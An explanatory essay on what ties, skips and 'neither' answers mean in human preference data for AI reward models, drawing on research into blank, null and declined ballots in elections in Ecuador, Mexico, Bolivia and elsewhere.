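# What "neither" and skipped answers mean in human preference data

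## Blank ballots and skipped comparisons

Human preference data are records of people's choices between the outputs of an AI system. A developer shows a person two answers to the same question and asks which is better, and many thousands of these judgements then help to train the system. Sometimes the person picks neither answer and instead calls the pair a tie, marks both as bad, says that they cannot judge, or presses skip. Each of these responses is a *non-choice*, and the developer usually has no record of the reason for it.

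Political scientists have studied the same problem in elections for much longer. Voters who hand in a ballot that supports nobody may be protesting, may know too little about the candidates, or may have made a mistake with the form. Alvarez, Kiewiet and Núñez (2016), in *A Taxonomy of Protest Voting*, concluded that researchers struggle to tell deliberately blank or spoiled ballots from accidental ones. Many studies use district totals, and the same conditions can produce both kinds, since a discontented voter may also be careless. Kouba and Lysek (2018), in *What Affects Invalid Voting?*, reviewed 54 studies and found contradictions in theory and evidence that have kept knowledge from accumulating.

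### Turning out and choosing nobody

Unlike someone who stays home, a voter who turns out but supports no candidate usually leaves a ballot, and its form depends on local rules. A *blank ballot* has no marks. A *null ballot*, also called a spoiled ballot, has marks that make it invalid, whether or not the voter intended that. Many official results report only the combined total of the two, as *invalid votes*. Voters in India and the US state of Nevada have a printed option for rejecting every candidate, called *none of the above* (NOTA). In the Canadian province of Ontario, voters can also refuse the ballot. CTV News' *Highest number of declined ballots submitted in Ontario since 1975* explains that they tell an officer at the poll that they decline to vote, and the officer counts the ballot separately from rejected and unmarked ones.

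Null ballots are the most mixed group. Bolivian law, which the country's electoral authority sets out in Fuente Directa's *Formas de votar para el 7 de marzo*, makes a vote null if the voter writes outside the boxes, marks two boxes in the same strip, or hands in a torn paper. A ballot with an insult written across it is therefore counted together with one marked wrongly by accident. Brazil's voting machines make accidents less likely. They have a key for a blank vote but none for a null one, so a voter casts a null vote by typing a number that belongs to no candidate and confirming it despite a "wrong number" warning. Even so, *Dos Efeitos da Votação*, a guide from the electoral court of Mato Grosso do Sul state (TRE-MS), attributes null votes to both error and protest.

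Countries also count blank votes differently. Spain's electoral law, which appears in *Section XIV, Escrutinio en las Mesas electorales* from ACE Project, an online encyclopaedia of election administration, treats an empty envelope as a blank vote and adds blanks to the candidates' votes to get the valid total. Each blank therefore slightly raises the number of votes a party needs to reach a percentage threshold. El Cronista's *Elecciones en España 2023* also described blanks as valid in that year's election. Brazil has discarded both blank and null votes since 1997. Before then, blanks counted towards the quotient for allocating seats.

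France takes a middle approach. Since a 2014 law, officials have counted blank votes separately from null ones and published the number, but they leave blanks out of the votes cast. In a written answer on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the government described a blank vote as one cast by a citizen who feels unable to accept any of the options, but nobody checks this interpretation with the voters.

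The legal effect of a vote for "none of the above" (NOTA) varies widely. In Colombia, a majority for the blank vote, which serves as a NOTA option, forces a new election. In Nevada's 2014 Democratic primary for governor, as Alvarez and colleagues recount, NOTA came first with 30%, but Robert Goodman won with 25%. Voters who know the rules have different reasons to choose NOTA in these two places, so a difference in NOTA rates doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in discontent.

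Separate counts at least distinguish between different acts. According to Elections Ontario's *Statistical Summary*, the province had 5,022,142 valid ballots, 17,789 rejected, 11,296 unmarked and 5,706 declined in 2025. Between the 2018 and 2022 elections, declined ballots fell from 22,684 to 4,245, while rejected ballots hardly changed, from 15,832 to 15,587. A combined total would have fallen by about half, hiding the stability in rejected ballots. The *Joint Opinion on the Electoral Code* of the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia, in the collection of Mexico's electoral tribunal, makes a similar case for separate counts, saying that many countries record blank ballots separately so that parties can analyse voter behaviour.

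The share of invalid votes varies widely between elections. ACE Project's *What is a “normal threshold” of invalid votes?* puts the average at an estimated 4.3% in national elections since 2000. For presidential elections, International IDEA's *Voter Turnout Database* lists 0.17% in Bulgaria in 2021 and 37.12% in Algeria in 2024. ACE Project's *Criteria to Determine when Votes should Count as Valid* says that counting officers should judge whether the voter's intention is reasonably clear. Someone who writes "yes" beside a name, for example, probably meant to vote for that person. This test helps officers identify a choice that was marked incorrectly, but it doesn't show why a voter made no choice.

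### From a comparison to a score

A *preference label* is a person's recorded judgement of which of two AI outputs is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, participants saw a query with two responses side by side. They chose one of five options (A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better) and could add a note explaining their choice. The researchers kept 821 of 972 judgements after removing incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour.

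The researchers could also put the same question to the same person again, which a secret ballot rules out. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated their judgements without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Some recorded preferences are therefore close to ties, and the "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

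Developers use the labels to train a *reward model*, which learns to score outputs. They then use the scores to train the AI system, making it more likely to produce answers that score well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual format, in which each entry holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. This format has no way to record that a person preferred neither.

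Most reward models rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one output is preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. It is about 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce such penalties, which raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

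The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so if A scores −8 and B scores −9, it is again 73%. The formula can therefore give the same probability for two excellent answers as for two dangerous ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that the training objective does not directly show whether a response is good in absolute terms. The formula also has no outcome for "neither", because the probabilities of preferring A and preferring B add up to one.

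People who train models on preference data often discard the non-choices, which can remove a lot of data. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), where a fixed rule rather than a person judged each pair, discarding ties left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons.

### The answers that name no winner

Labelling tasks differ in which non-choices they offer. The main ones are these:

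| Option | What the labeller reports by choosing it |
|---|---|
| Tie | The two answers are equally good, or equally bad |
| Both good | Both answers are acceptable, and neither stands out |
| Both bad | Neither answer is acceptable |
| Neither valid | Neither output counts as an answer to the prompt |
| Cannot judge | The labeller lacks something needed to compare them |
| Incomparable | Each answer is better in some respect, and the labeller cannot weigh one respect against another |
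| Skip | Nothing, except that the labeller moved on |

Real tasks rarely offer all seven, and they often merge several into one button. The human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had a single label for "both bad" and "cannot judge", although the first is about the answers and the second may be about the labeller. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), "tie" covered pairs of comparable quality as well as pairs with no clear winner. Even with a full set of buttons, the reason people report can differ from their actual reason.

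### Six reasons for the same click

One button press can leave out much of a rater's judgment, as this invented example shows. A patient asks a chatbot: "I take warfarin and I have a headache. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of bleeding. Answer A says in two sentences not to take ibuprofen and to ask a pharmacist what to use. Answer B recommends paracetamol and gives a dose, but doesn't warn about ibuprofen until its fourth paragraph. Neither answer mentions that a sudden, severe headache in someone on warfarin can mean bleeding in the brain and needs emergency care.

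Six labellers see the same pair on a screen with three buttons: "A is better", "B is better" and "Neither / skip". All six press "Neither / skip".

Ruth, an emergency nurse, notices the missing warning and would not want a patient to receive either answer. She makes a *rejection*, a non-choice made because every option is unacceptable. French voters have done something similar in run-off elections. A 1973 study by Rosenthal and Sen, summarised by Alvarez and colleagues, found far more blank and spoiled ballots among people whose preferred party had dropped out after the first round.

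Tomás refuses to rank any medical pair because he thinks a company should not build medical advice on the opinions of people paid by the click. He objects to the task rather than the answers, so his refusal is a *protest against the process*. The best-known electoral counterpart is Peru's 2000 presidential run-off. The challenger, Alejandro Toledo, withdrew because he doubted the vote would be fair, and urged his supporters to leave their ballots blank or write a slogan such as "no to fraud" on them. About 31% of the ballots cast were blank or spoiled.

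Ines has never heard of warfarin and cannot tell whether either answer is safe. Her reason for not choosing is *ignorance*, a lack of the knowledge needed to judge. Karl has that knowledge and prefers B, but he presses "neither" to report that he found no errors, because that is what "neither" meant in the task he worked on that morning. His reason is *confusion*, which means a non-choice produced by misunderstanding the instructions, the form or the interface.

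Mei could work out an opinion in a few minutes, but this is her two-hundredth pair of the day, and she presses the third button because it brings up the next pair fastest. Survey researchers call this *satisficing*, which means giving the easiest acceptable answer to avoid the effort of judging.

Owen, a pharmacist, has read both answers twice and cannot rank one above the other. A is hard to misread, while B offers the patient something to take. If he finds them *equal*, a small improvement to A, such as a pharmacy helpline number, should make him prefer A. If he is just as undecided after the improvement, the answers are probably *incomparable* for him. In both cases, his non-choice is a considered judgement about this pair.

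Real labellers will not fit these six cases so neatly. Ines might have looked up warfarin if she had been less tired, and Ruth may share some of Tomás's doubts about the job. But the cases call for different action, so it helps a developer to know even roughly which is which.

Ruth's click is a reason to get a better answer written and to find a way to record that both of these fall short. Ines's is a reason to send the pair to someone with medical training. Karl has a usable preference for B, which the developer could recover by fixing the instructions and asking him again. Mei's response is a reason to change the workload or the pay, and to show the pair to another labeller. Tomás objects to how the company runs the project, so adding labellers would not address his objection. Only Owen's response belongs in the data more or less unchanged, as evidence that the two scores should be close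 or that the task should ask about safety and usefulness separately.

The file holds six identical rows. A developer who deletes them loses Ruth's safety warning and Karl's preference. Entering them as ties trains the reward model to score the two answers alike, even though at most one of the six people thought they were equally good.

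## Theories of why people decline to choose

A developer who cannot tell why labellers pressed "neither" can change one thing about the task and see whether the share of non-choices rises or falls. Economists, political scientists, survey researchers and philosophers have proposed reasons why people decline to choose, and their theories differ on which changes should affect that share.

### Nothing good enough

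Someone who is free to walk away from an offer will accept it only if it beats walking away. Economists call the value of choosing nothing the *outside option*. A person with one job offer turns it down if staying out of work seems better. For Ruth, the emergency nurse in the warfarin example, the outside option is the value of the patient receiving no answer.

Gerasimou (2016) built a formal model of this behaviour in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*. A person in the model ranks all the options and takes the best one available if it lies above a fixed threshold, and otherwise takes nothing. Someone who rejects two options together should therefore also reject each of them alone, so Ruth should say no if the developer asks her only whether to send answer A to the patient.

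Rejecting both answers also leaves their ranking unrecorded. Ruth may think B much less dangerous than A, but nobody can tell that from her choices because she never picks either. In practice, the threshold doesn't always stay fixed. Gerasimou cites work by Dhar and Sherman (1996), who found that people may turn down a pair of options when its bad features stand out but choose from the same pair when its good features do. Telling labellers to look for faults first could therefore make them reject the same answers more often.

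Elections complicate this theory, because in most of them some candidate takes office no matter how many people vote for nobody. People who cast blank ballots must therefore have some other reason. On the expressive account, they value the act of refusing, whatever its effect. Alvarez and colleagues describe an early version by Stiefbold, who studied West German elections in 1965. He thought that some people who spoiled their ballots were highly political and knew exactly what kind of party they wanted but could not find it on the ballot, and that others had turned out under social pressure and did not care who won.

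On the signalling account, voters want somebody to notice their protest and respond. Kselman and Niou (2011) modelled people who desert their favourite party to show it that they are dissatisfied. Myatt (2015) added that the protest works only if enough people join it, but the favourite party loses if too many do, so each protester has to guess what the others will do. In the first round of France's 2002 presidential election, according to a study by Blais that Alvarez and colleagues summarise, over 40% of the people who preferred the Socialist Lionel Jospin voted for someone else, confident that he would reach the run-off, but he was eliminated. These models are about votes for a rival party, but a blank ballot also withholds support from the favourite.

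The two accounts differ on the effect of an audience. A signal is worth sending only if someone will read it, so voters who want to send one should cast more blank ballots when officials publish a separate count of them, or when a party leader has called for blank ballots and everyone knows what they mean. Likewise, labellers who want to send a signal should press "both bad" more often if they know an editor reviews those pairs. Expressive refusals should continue even if nobody reads them.

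In both accounts, whether someone protests doesn't depend only on the quality of the options. Tomás, who objects to the task itself, would also refuse to choose between two excellent answers. He might change his mind if the company changed how it used the labels.

### Leaving the decision to people who know more

In the 1994 Illinois elections, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) argued that the effort of voting cannot easily explain the gap. The voters were already at the polls, and the amendment came first on the ballot, so they had not grown tired before reaching it. They proposed that a voter who knows little can do better by abstaining, even when voting takes no effort and the voter has a favourite.

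They reason by analogy with auctions. When several companies bid for an oil lease of uncertain value, the winner is usually the one that overestimated it most. A careful bidder therefore asks what must be true about the other estimates if their bid is the highest. A careful voter should likewise ask what must be true if their vote changes the result.

Suppose that A is the right choice with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. One voter knows which is right and always votes for it. A second voter knows only the probabilities, and a coin toss settles any tie. If the second voter abstains, the informed voter decides alone and the result is right with probability 1. If the second voter always votes for A, the result is certainly right when A is the right choice, but when B is the right choice the two votes cancel out and the coin is right half the time:

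0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

Always voting for B is worse still, at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The uninformed voter believes A is probably right, but voting for A can only do harm. When A is right, the informed voter has already chosen it, so the extra vote changes the result only when A is wrong.

In the full model, some voters are partisans, who back the same candidate whatever the facts. The rest are independents, and only some of them know the facts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer give an example in which 36% of the electorate are partisans of one candidate, 28% are partisans of the other, and 36% are independents. A tenth of the independents are informed, so about 32% of the electorate are uninformed independents. In a large election, uninformed independents making up about 8% of the electorate vote for the candidate with fewer partisans, which cancels the other side's advantage. They may do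 this even if they think that candidate is probably the worse one. The other uninformed independents, about 24% of the electorate, abstain and leave the decision to the informed independents. If more independents learned the facts, fewer people would abstain.

Fey and Kim's (2000) comment on *The Swing Voter's Curse* addresses an error in that paper and restates its central result for poorly informed voters who are indifferent between the two candidates. *Aggregating Information by Voting* extends the reasoning to an electorate in which everyone leans one way or the other. Many people still abstain because the others are more likely to be right. Their choice depends on how much they know compared with everyone else, so a family doctor might skip the warfarin pair if she expected pharmacists to judge it too.

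People behave somewhat like this in experiments. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), the researchers varied the share of partisans and the prior odds, and participants adjusted their votes in the direction the theory predicts, but by less than the full amount. Turnout and margins of victory were close to the predicted values. Participants acted as if they understood the curse, but they may not have worked through the argument.

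The argument fails when a comparison has only one labeller. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example assumes at least one informed voter, but if Ines, who has never heard of warfarin, is the only person to see a pair, nobody better informed decides in her place. Suppose she thinks A has a 60% chance of being the better answer. If she abstains and the developer tosses a coin, the label has a 50% chance of being right. Choosing A raises that to 60%, so she should choose. If the developer discards skipped pairs instead, she should choose only if a label with a 60% chance of being right is better than no label.

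Between these cases, an informed colleague sees the same pair with probability *p*. The rules for votes and ties are the same as before. Abstaining gives the right result with probability 0.5 + 0.5*p*, and choosing A does so with probability 0.6 + 0.2*p*, so abstaining is better only if *p* is above one third. To tell whether abstaining helps, Ines therefore needs to know how many people will judge the pair and how much they know.

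Ines may also skip because a guess doesn't seem worth the time it takes to read two medical answers. Matsusaka's (1992) theory, which Feddersen and Pesendorfer contrast with their own, assumes that voting takes time or effort. It predicts that people who know little are less willing to vote because they expect less benefit from it. The same reasoning applies to a lone labeller. Both theories predict that Ines will skip less if she learns about warfarin. But only on Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory would she have a new reason to skip if the developer told her that a pharmacist will judge the same pair.

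### Mistakes with the form

If confusion causes non-choices, they should be more common on more complex forms. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of a slip at each step, independent of any other slips. The chance of at least one slip is 2% on a one-step form, about 10% with five steps and about 18% with ten.

Election administrators track the *residual vote*, the share of cast ballots that go uncounted. Alvarez and colleagues note that the Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project found a link between this share and the type of voting equipment. Voters' opinions of the candidates should not depend on the machine, so the link suggests that some uncounted ballots come from voters' mistakes or from the equipment itself.

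A form can also mislead people who fill it in without mistakes. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), a review of how people answer questionnaires, reports that respondents find meaning in details the designer chose arbitrarily. For example, renumbering a rating scale from "0 to 10" to "−5 to +5" can shift the answers, because some people take the first scale to measure the amount of one quality and the second to run between two opposites. Scales work better when every point has a label in words.

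Karl made this kind of mistake when he gave "neither" the meaning it had in his previous task. Random slips by different labellers partly cancel out, but a misreading that many labellers share pushes their answers in the same direction, and hiring more people with the same background won't correct it.

Simplifying a form should mean making it clearer, not removing options. Krosnick notes that people generally pick from the listed answers even when the best one is missing, so a screen with only "A is better" and "B is better" would eliminate non-choices but not most of the reasons for them.

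### Saving effort

Krosnick explains that to answer a question well, a person has to interpret it, search their memory for relevant information, combine what they find into a judgement, and translate that judgement into one of the available answers. On her two-hundredth pair of the day, Mei has to decide what counts as "better", recall what she knows about the two drugs, weigh a clear warning against a useful suggestion, and choose the button that matches her judgement.

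People who don't want to do all this work can reduce it in two ways. In *weak satisficing*, they go through all four steps, but less carefully. In *strong satisficing*, they skip the memory search and the judgement and give an answer that merely looks reasonable. "Don't know" works well for this because it is a safe answer that they don't have to defend.

Krosnick proposes that people are more likely to satisfice when the task is harder and when they have less ability or motivation. Ability includes practice in thinking about the topic, so some people who seem ignorant may be satisficing because reaching a view would take them more work than it would take an expert. Motivation depends on how tired people are, whether the topic matters to them, and whether they believe their answers will be useful. If he is right, Mei is likely to skip more often late in the day and on long or technical pairs,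 even if the answers being compared are no worse. The experiments in *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality* support the prediction about timing, since more people chose no-opinion options later in a survey.

People who satisfice can also save effort by taking the first acceptable answer or picking at random instead of declining to choose. Krosnick found that when people read a list of choices, any effect of the order favours the ones near the top. If the developer removed the third button, Mei might choose whichever answer appeared first, so the non-choice rate would fall to zero while the data got worse.

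Gerasimou offers a related model of *overload*, in which people choose nothing when a decision is too complex for them. Complexity can mean either the number of options or the time needed to go through them relative to the time a person is willing to spend. In the second sense, two very long answers can be as discouraging as a long list of short ones. A clearly better option would not help, because the overloaded person never looks closely enough to find it.

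### Neither better, worse nor equal

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopaedia. He found two attractive ones, could not decide between them and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one. Gerasimou uses this anecdote, from Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), to show what a threshold cannot explain, since Schelling left without buying even though each encyclopaedia was better than nothing.

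In Gerasimou's model of such cases, a person chooses an option only if they consider it at least as good as every other option. If they can't compare two options, they choose neither. Owen, the pharmacist who cannot rank the two warfarin answers, would accept either one if it were offered alone, whereas Ruth would reject it. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues tested a model of this type in an experiment that allowed people to put off choosing. The model explained their behaviour better than the standard one, in which people can rank all the options.

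Some philosophers argue that the difficulty of choosing can lie in the options themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

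The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this reasoning the *small-improvement argument*. In general form, it has three premises:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equal, anything better than A would also be better than B. The second and third premises rule that out, so A is neither better than B, nor worse than B, nor equal to it.

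Critics reply that the person may just not know which option is better. Other critics, such as the philosopher John Broome, attribute these cases to vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. "Better than" may have borderline cases too, in which it is neither true nor false that one career is better than the other.

Chang thinks there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem equally creative either. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, leading from that one up to Michelangelo. Chang argues that no single small step could make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and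 Michelangelo must be comparable. Her critics dispute whether this holds for every step.

This debate affects how developers should treat disagreement, though they don't need to settle it. In Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two things are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one. Two careful pharmacists could then label the warfarin pair differently without either making a mistake. If they disagree because they lack knowledge, at least one of them is wrong, and more information should lead them to agree.

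Adding a pharmacy helpline number to answer A can show whether a labeller finds the two answers equal or incomparable, but only if the labeller has weighed both, as Owen has. Ines would also remain undecided after the change, because she still can't tell whether either answer is safe, and Mei would press the same button without noticing the number. The developer should at least check the second premise by asking labellers whether the new version of A is better than the old one. If a labeller can't see the improvement, their indecision between the new version and B doesn't show how A compares with B.

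The wording of the question matters too. Chang argues in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that two things are comparable or incomparable only in some respect, which she calls the *covering consideration*. The question "Which answer is better?" doesn't specify that respect. Owen might easily say which answer is harder to misread and which is more useful, but not which is better overall. If he no longer hesitates when asked a more specific question, his difficulty was in weighing the two respects against each other.

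### What should change the non-choice rate

The table compares four changes to a labelling task. The first improves both answers by the same amount. The second gives labellers information about the subject, such as a note on how warfarin interacts with painkillers. The third makes the instructions and buttons clearer but keeps every option. The fourth rewards careful work, for example by paying labellers for agreeing with an expert's judgement on test pairs. A bonus for each finished pair would reward speed and encourage satisficing.

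A fall in "neither" and skipped answers is useful evidence only if people are not guessing instead. Labellers who expect a reward for naming a winner may pick one at random, and their answers may then change when they see the same pair again.

Protest looks much like considered judgements such as Owen's in the table, because none of the four changes directly addresses either. They should differ in the pairs on which they occur. Tomás refuses every medical pair, while Owen hesitates only over pairs that are close or hard to weigh.

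| Reason for the non-choice | Both answers improve | Information supplied | Form simplified | Careful work rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Falls once an answer is good enough | Rises or falls, depending on whether it reveals faults or merits | No change | Little change |
| Protest against the process | No change | No change | No change | Little change, unless pay is the grievance |
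| Ignorance | Little change, because the labeller cannot judge the improvement | Falls | No change | Falls if labellers can look things up |
| Confusion | No change | No change | Falls | Falls slightly if labellers reread the instructions |
| Satisficing | Little change | Falls if judging gets easier, rises if there is more to read | Falls, because choosing takes less effort | Falls |
| Equality or incomparability | No change | Little change | No change, unless the new wording names a specific respect | Little change |

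## What election returns and opened ballots show

Election researchers usually can't change one thing at a time, as a developer can in a labelling task, so they compare places and years that already differ. Some ballots list more candidates, some districts have better-educated voters, and some countries fine people who don't vote. Confusion should produce more invalid votes where the ballot is harder to fill in, and protest should produce more where voters have more to object to.

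### Patterns across many elections

Kouba and Lysek combined the results of all the existing studies of invalid voting that used totals for districts or countries. They found four important factors: compulsory voting, the quality of democracy, fragmentation (how widely votes are spread among parties) and the closeness of the race. Invalid votes tend to be more common where voting is compulsory, where democracy is weaker and where more parties compete.

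These factors help predict where invalid votes will be common, but most of them are consistent with several explanations. Compulsory voting brings in both people who know little about politics and people who dislike every party. A long list of parties makes mistakes more likely, but it can also be a sign that no party has much support. Only the quality of democracy points fairly clearly to protest.

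*Opening the Opaque Blank Box* (Pilet, Sanhueza and colleagues, 2019) describes some studies that link a larger number of parties to fewer invalid votes and others that link it to more. Both could be right, because a new party gives some dissatisfied voters somebody to support, which reduces rejection, but also makes the ballot longer, which increases mistakes. Similarly, research cited in *¿Error técnico o veto ciudadano?* (Hernández Quintana, 2026) found that schooling reduces mistakes but encourages people to spoil their ballots on purpose.

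### Totals describe places, not people

Because ballots are secret, researchers can't tell which residents of a town cast null votes, even when they know how many were cast and how educated the residents are on average. Inferring what individuals did from figures like these is a mistake statisticians call the *ecological fallacy*.

Take two invented towns with 1,000 voters each:

| Town | Left school early | Stayed at school | Null votes |
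|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 600 | 400 | 60 |
| Riverside | 200 | 800 | 20 |

Hillside has three times as many early leavers as Riverside and three times as many null votes, but the null votes could come from confusion due to a lack of schooling or from protest. If one early leaver in ten made a mistake with the form, the result would be exactly these totals. The totals would also be the same if no early leaver cast a null vote and 60 of Hillside's 400 better-educated voters spoiled their ballots because they were angry about how the town was run, while only 20 of the 800 in Riverside did so because people there had less to complain about.

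Extreme totals do narrow the possibilities. If Hillside had cast 700 null votes, at least 300 of them would have had to come from early leavers, because only 400 other people voted.

Skip rates in a labelling project carry the same risk. If batches with more medical questions have more skips, the labellers may be skipping the medical questions. Or they may be skipping the easy questions that follow, because the medical ones have worn them out. A developer can usually tell which from the full records, but not from the total for each batch.

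### Blank and null votes in Ecuador

When blank and null votes are counted separately, researchers can at least check whether they follow the same pattern. *Invalid Votes as Protest* (Carrión-Yaguana and Carroll, 2024) does this for Ecuador's 2014 and 2019 mayoral elections. Voting is compulsory there for most adults. In 2014, President Rafael Correa's party dominated politics, and its opponents had reason to think elections were unfair. By 2019, Correa had left office, his party had split, and many more candidates were running.

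The researchers measured support for Correa's party in about 1,000 parishes by its share of the 2017 presidential vote. They allowed for schooling, the number of candidates, turnout and several other differences. In 2014, a parish where the party's share was 10 percentage points lower had a null vote share about half a point higher. Blank votes showed no such pattern. In 2019, the link between opposition and null votes was less than half as strong and could have been due to chance.

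This pattern fits a protest against one-party dominance, but the effect is modest. An extra year of average schooling went with a bigger difference in 2014, about one point fewer null votes and one point fewer blanks. Each extra candidate went with roughly 0.4 points more of both. Ignorance and confusion therefore remain likely causes of many null votes, even in the year when protest was most likely. The fall between the two elections is also uncertain because, if the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is only about 1.5 times its standard error, a measure of how much a result may vary by chance.

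A second contest on the same day in 2019 provides stronger evidence. Ecuadorians were also electing a council that helps appoint officials such as the attorney general. Correa had created the council, and many of his opponents wanted to abolish it. Politicians and commentators used social media and websites to urge voters to demand its abolition by spoiling their council ballots. On average, 15% of a municipality's council votes were null and 36% were blank.

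Parishes with more schooling cast fewer null votes in the mayoral race but more in the council race, about 1.7 points more for each extra year of schooling. The same people were voting in the same places on the same day, so a general tendency to make mistakes cannot explain the reversal. The council figures also come from the simplest of the three council ballots, on which people could vote for only one candidate. Blank votes, in contrast, remained more common where people had less schooling, as might be expected for a little-known institution. Similarly, in an earlier survey of Bolivian voters, people who said they had spoiled their ballots on purpose tended to know more about politics than those who had left them blank.

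The link between opposition to Correa and null council votes was also strongest in parishes with more internet subscriptions, where more people were likely to have seen the campaign. Carrión-Yaguana and Carroll found no such difference in the mayoral races. Their internet figures came from the 2010 census, and well-connected parishes differ from others in many ways, so this is indirect evidence that the campaign worked. But it suggests why null votes meant different things in the two contests. A spoiled mayoral ballot had no agreed meaning, while voters who spoiled the council ballot could expect other people to understand it as a call for abolition.

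### Mexico's judicial election

In June 2025 Mexicans elected federal judges, from the Supreme Court down to the district courts, under a reform that critics feared would politicise the judiciary. Turnout was 13%. Hernández Quintana found that 19.6% to 30.1% of votes were invalid, depending on the office, compared with an average of about 3.4% in earlier federal elections. In the Supreme Court race, 22.8% of votes were invalid and the leading candidate received 5.3%.

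The 2025 percentages are not strictly comparable with the 3.4% because they are shares of votes rather than voters. People could cast several votes on one ballot, so one person could add several invalid votes to the total.

| Office | Invalid votes |
|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 22.8% |
| Judicial Disciplinary Tribunal | 22.0% |
| Electoral Tribunal, Superior Chamber | 19.6% |
| Electoral Tribunal, regional chambers | 21.3% |
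| Collegiate circuit courts | 30.1% |
| District courts | 29.8% |

Protest against electing judges doesn't easily explain why the rate was about 10 points higher for the circuit courts than for the Electoral Tribunal's Superior Chamber. Turnout was almost identical in all six contests, and a person who objected to electing judges at all had the same reason to spoil every ballot. Voters may have known less about the candidates for lower courts, found the choice poorer or had more trouble with the form.

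Hernández Quintana compared Mexico's 32 states in four regression models. Each tested a different explanation for the invalid votes in the Supreme Court race:

- **Politicisation.** The judicial election went with an invalid share about 8.4 points higher than in an ordinary election. The share was also higher in states where more people saw elections as unfair or distrusted institutions, but these links were weak enough to be chance.
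- **Technical error.** Schooling, literacy and exposure to information campaigns had no detectable effect. States with lower turnout had more invalid votes.
- **Long-standing opposition.** A state's history of voting against the governing party did not predict its invalid votes.
- **Rejection of what was on offer.** States with more parties and closer party competition had more invalid votes.

Hernández Quintana concluded that the invalid votes signaled dissent, and that most did not come from mistakes, apathy or ignorance. But Hernández Quintana also warns in a footnote that totals of this kind cannot show what an individual voter intended or conclusively separate error from deliberate rejection, and notes in another that an unmarked ballot may reflect confusion, unfamiliarity with the procedure or a conscious decision.

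The evidence supports the footnotes better than the conclusion. With only 32 states, a real effect of schooling could easily go undetected. The schooling figures also describe everyone in a state, but only about one person in eight voted, and those voters may have been unusual. The measures of distrust come from a 2020 survey, before the reform existed.

The large effect of the judicial election itself is hard to interpret too. The election was controversial, the ballot was unfamiliar and many candidates were little known, so protest, ignorance and confusion could all have increased together. Hernández Quintana reports 32 observations, one for each state, but a variable marking the 2025 election would have the same value in all 32, so its effect could not be estimated from them. The comparison with ordinary elections must therefore use further data that the article does not describe.

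Low turnout doesn't show that people spoiled their ballots on purpose either. Hernández Quintana argues that people who made the effort to vote when most others stayed at home were unlikely to spoil their ballots through carelessness. That is plausible, but low turnout and spoiled ballots could go together for other reasons. For example, if local organisations brought people to the polls and showed them how to fill in the ballot, turnout would rise and mistakes would fall.

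### Bolivia's null-vote campaign

Two months later, Bolivia held a presidential election in which the intention behind many null votes was much clearer. A court had barred former president Evo Morales from standing again, and he asked his supporters to cast null votes. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Bolivia 2025 Final Report* describes how he opened campaign offices for the null vote in the week before the election. On election day, many supporters posted photos or videos of their spoiled ballots.

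*Shifting Political Cycles* (Velasco Guachalla, 2026) reports that null votes made up 19.6% of the total in 2025, compared with a historical norm of around 5%. If ordinary null votes stayed near 5%, about three quarters of the null votes in 2025 were additional. The lowest municipal share was 4.9%, close to the old national norm, while the share in Villa Tunari, Morales's political stronghold, was 84%. Accidents could not plausibly explain a share that high, and an unusually difficult ballot would have raised the share across the country.

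Bolivia's rate was close to the rate for some of the Mexican offices, but the evidence about motive is much better because Morales had announced in advance what a null vote would mean. Without his request, an outsider would have had to guess why so many people in Villa Tunari spoiled their ballots. Even so, not every null vote was a vote for his position, since the national total still included the usual mistakes and the protests of people who had no interest in Morales.

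The announcement also didn't separate two motives. Some supporters may have been rejecting every candidate while others were protesting the ban on Morales, and the campaign invited both groups to make the same mark. Similarly, a developer would make the "both bad" button easier to interpret by announcing that it means "neither answer should reach a user", but Tomás, who objects to the task itself, might still press it if he had no other way to object.

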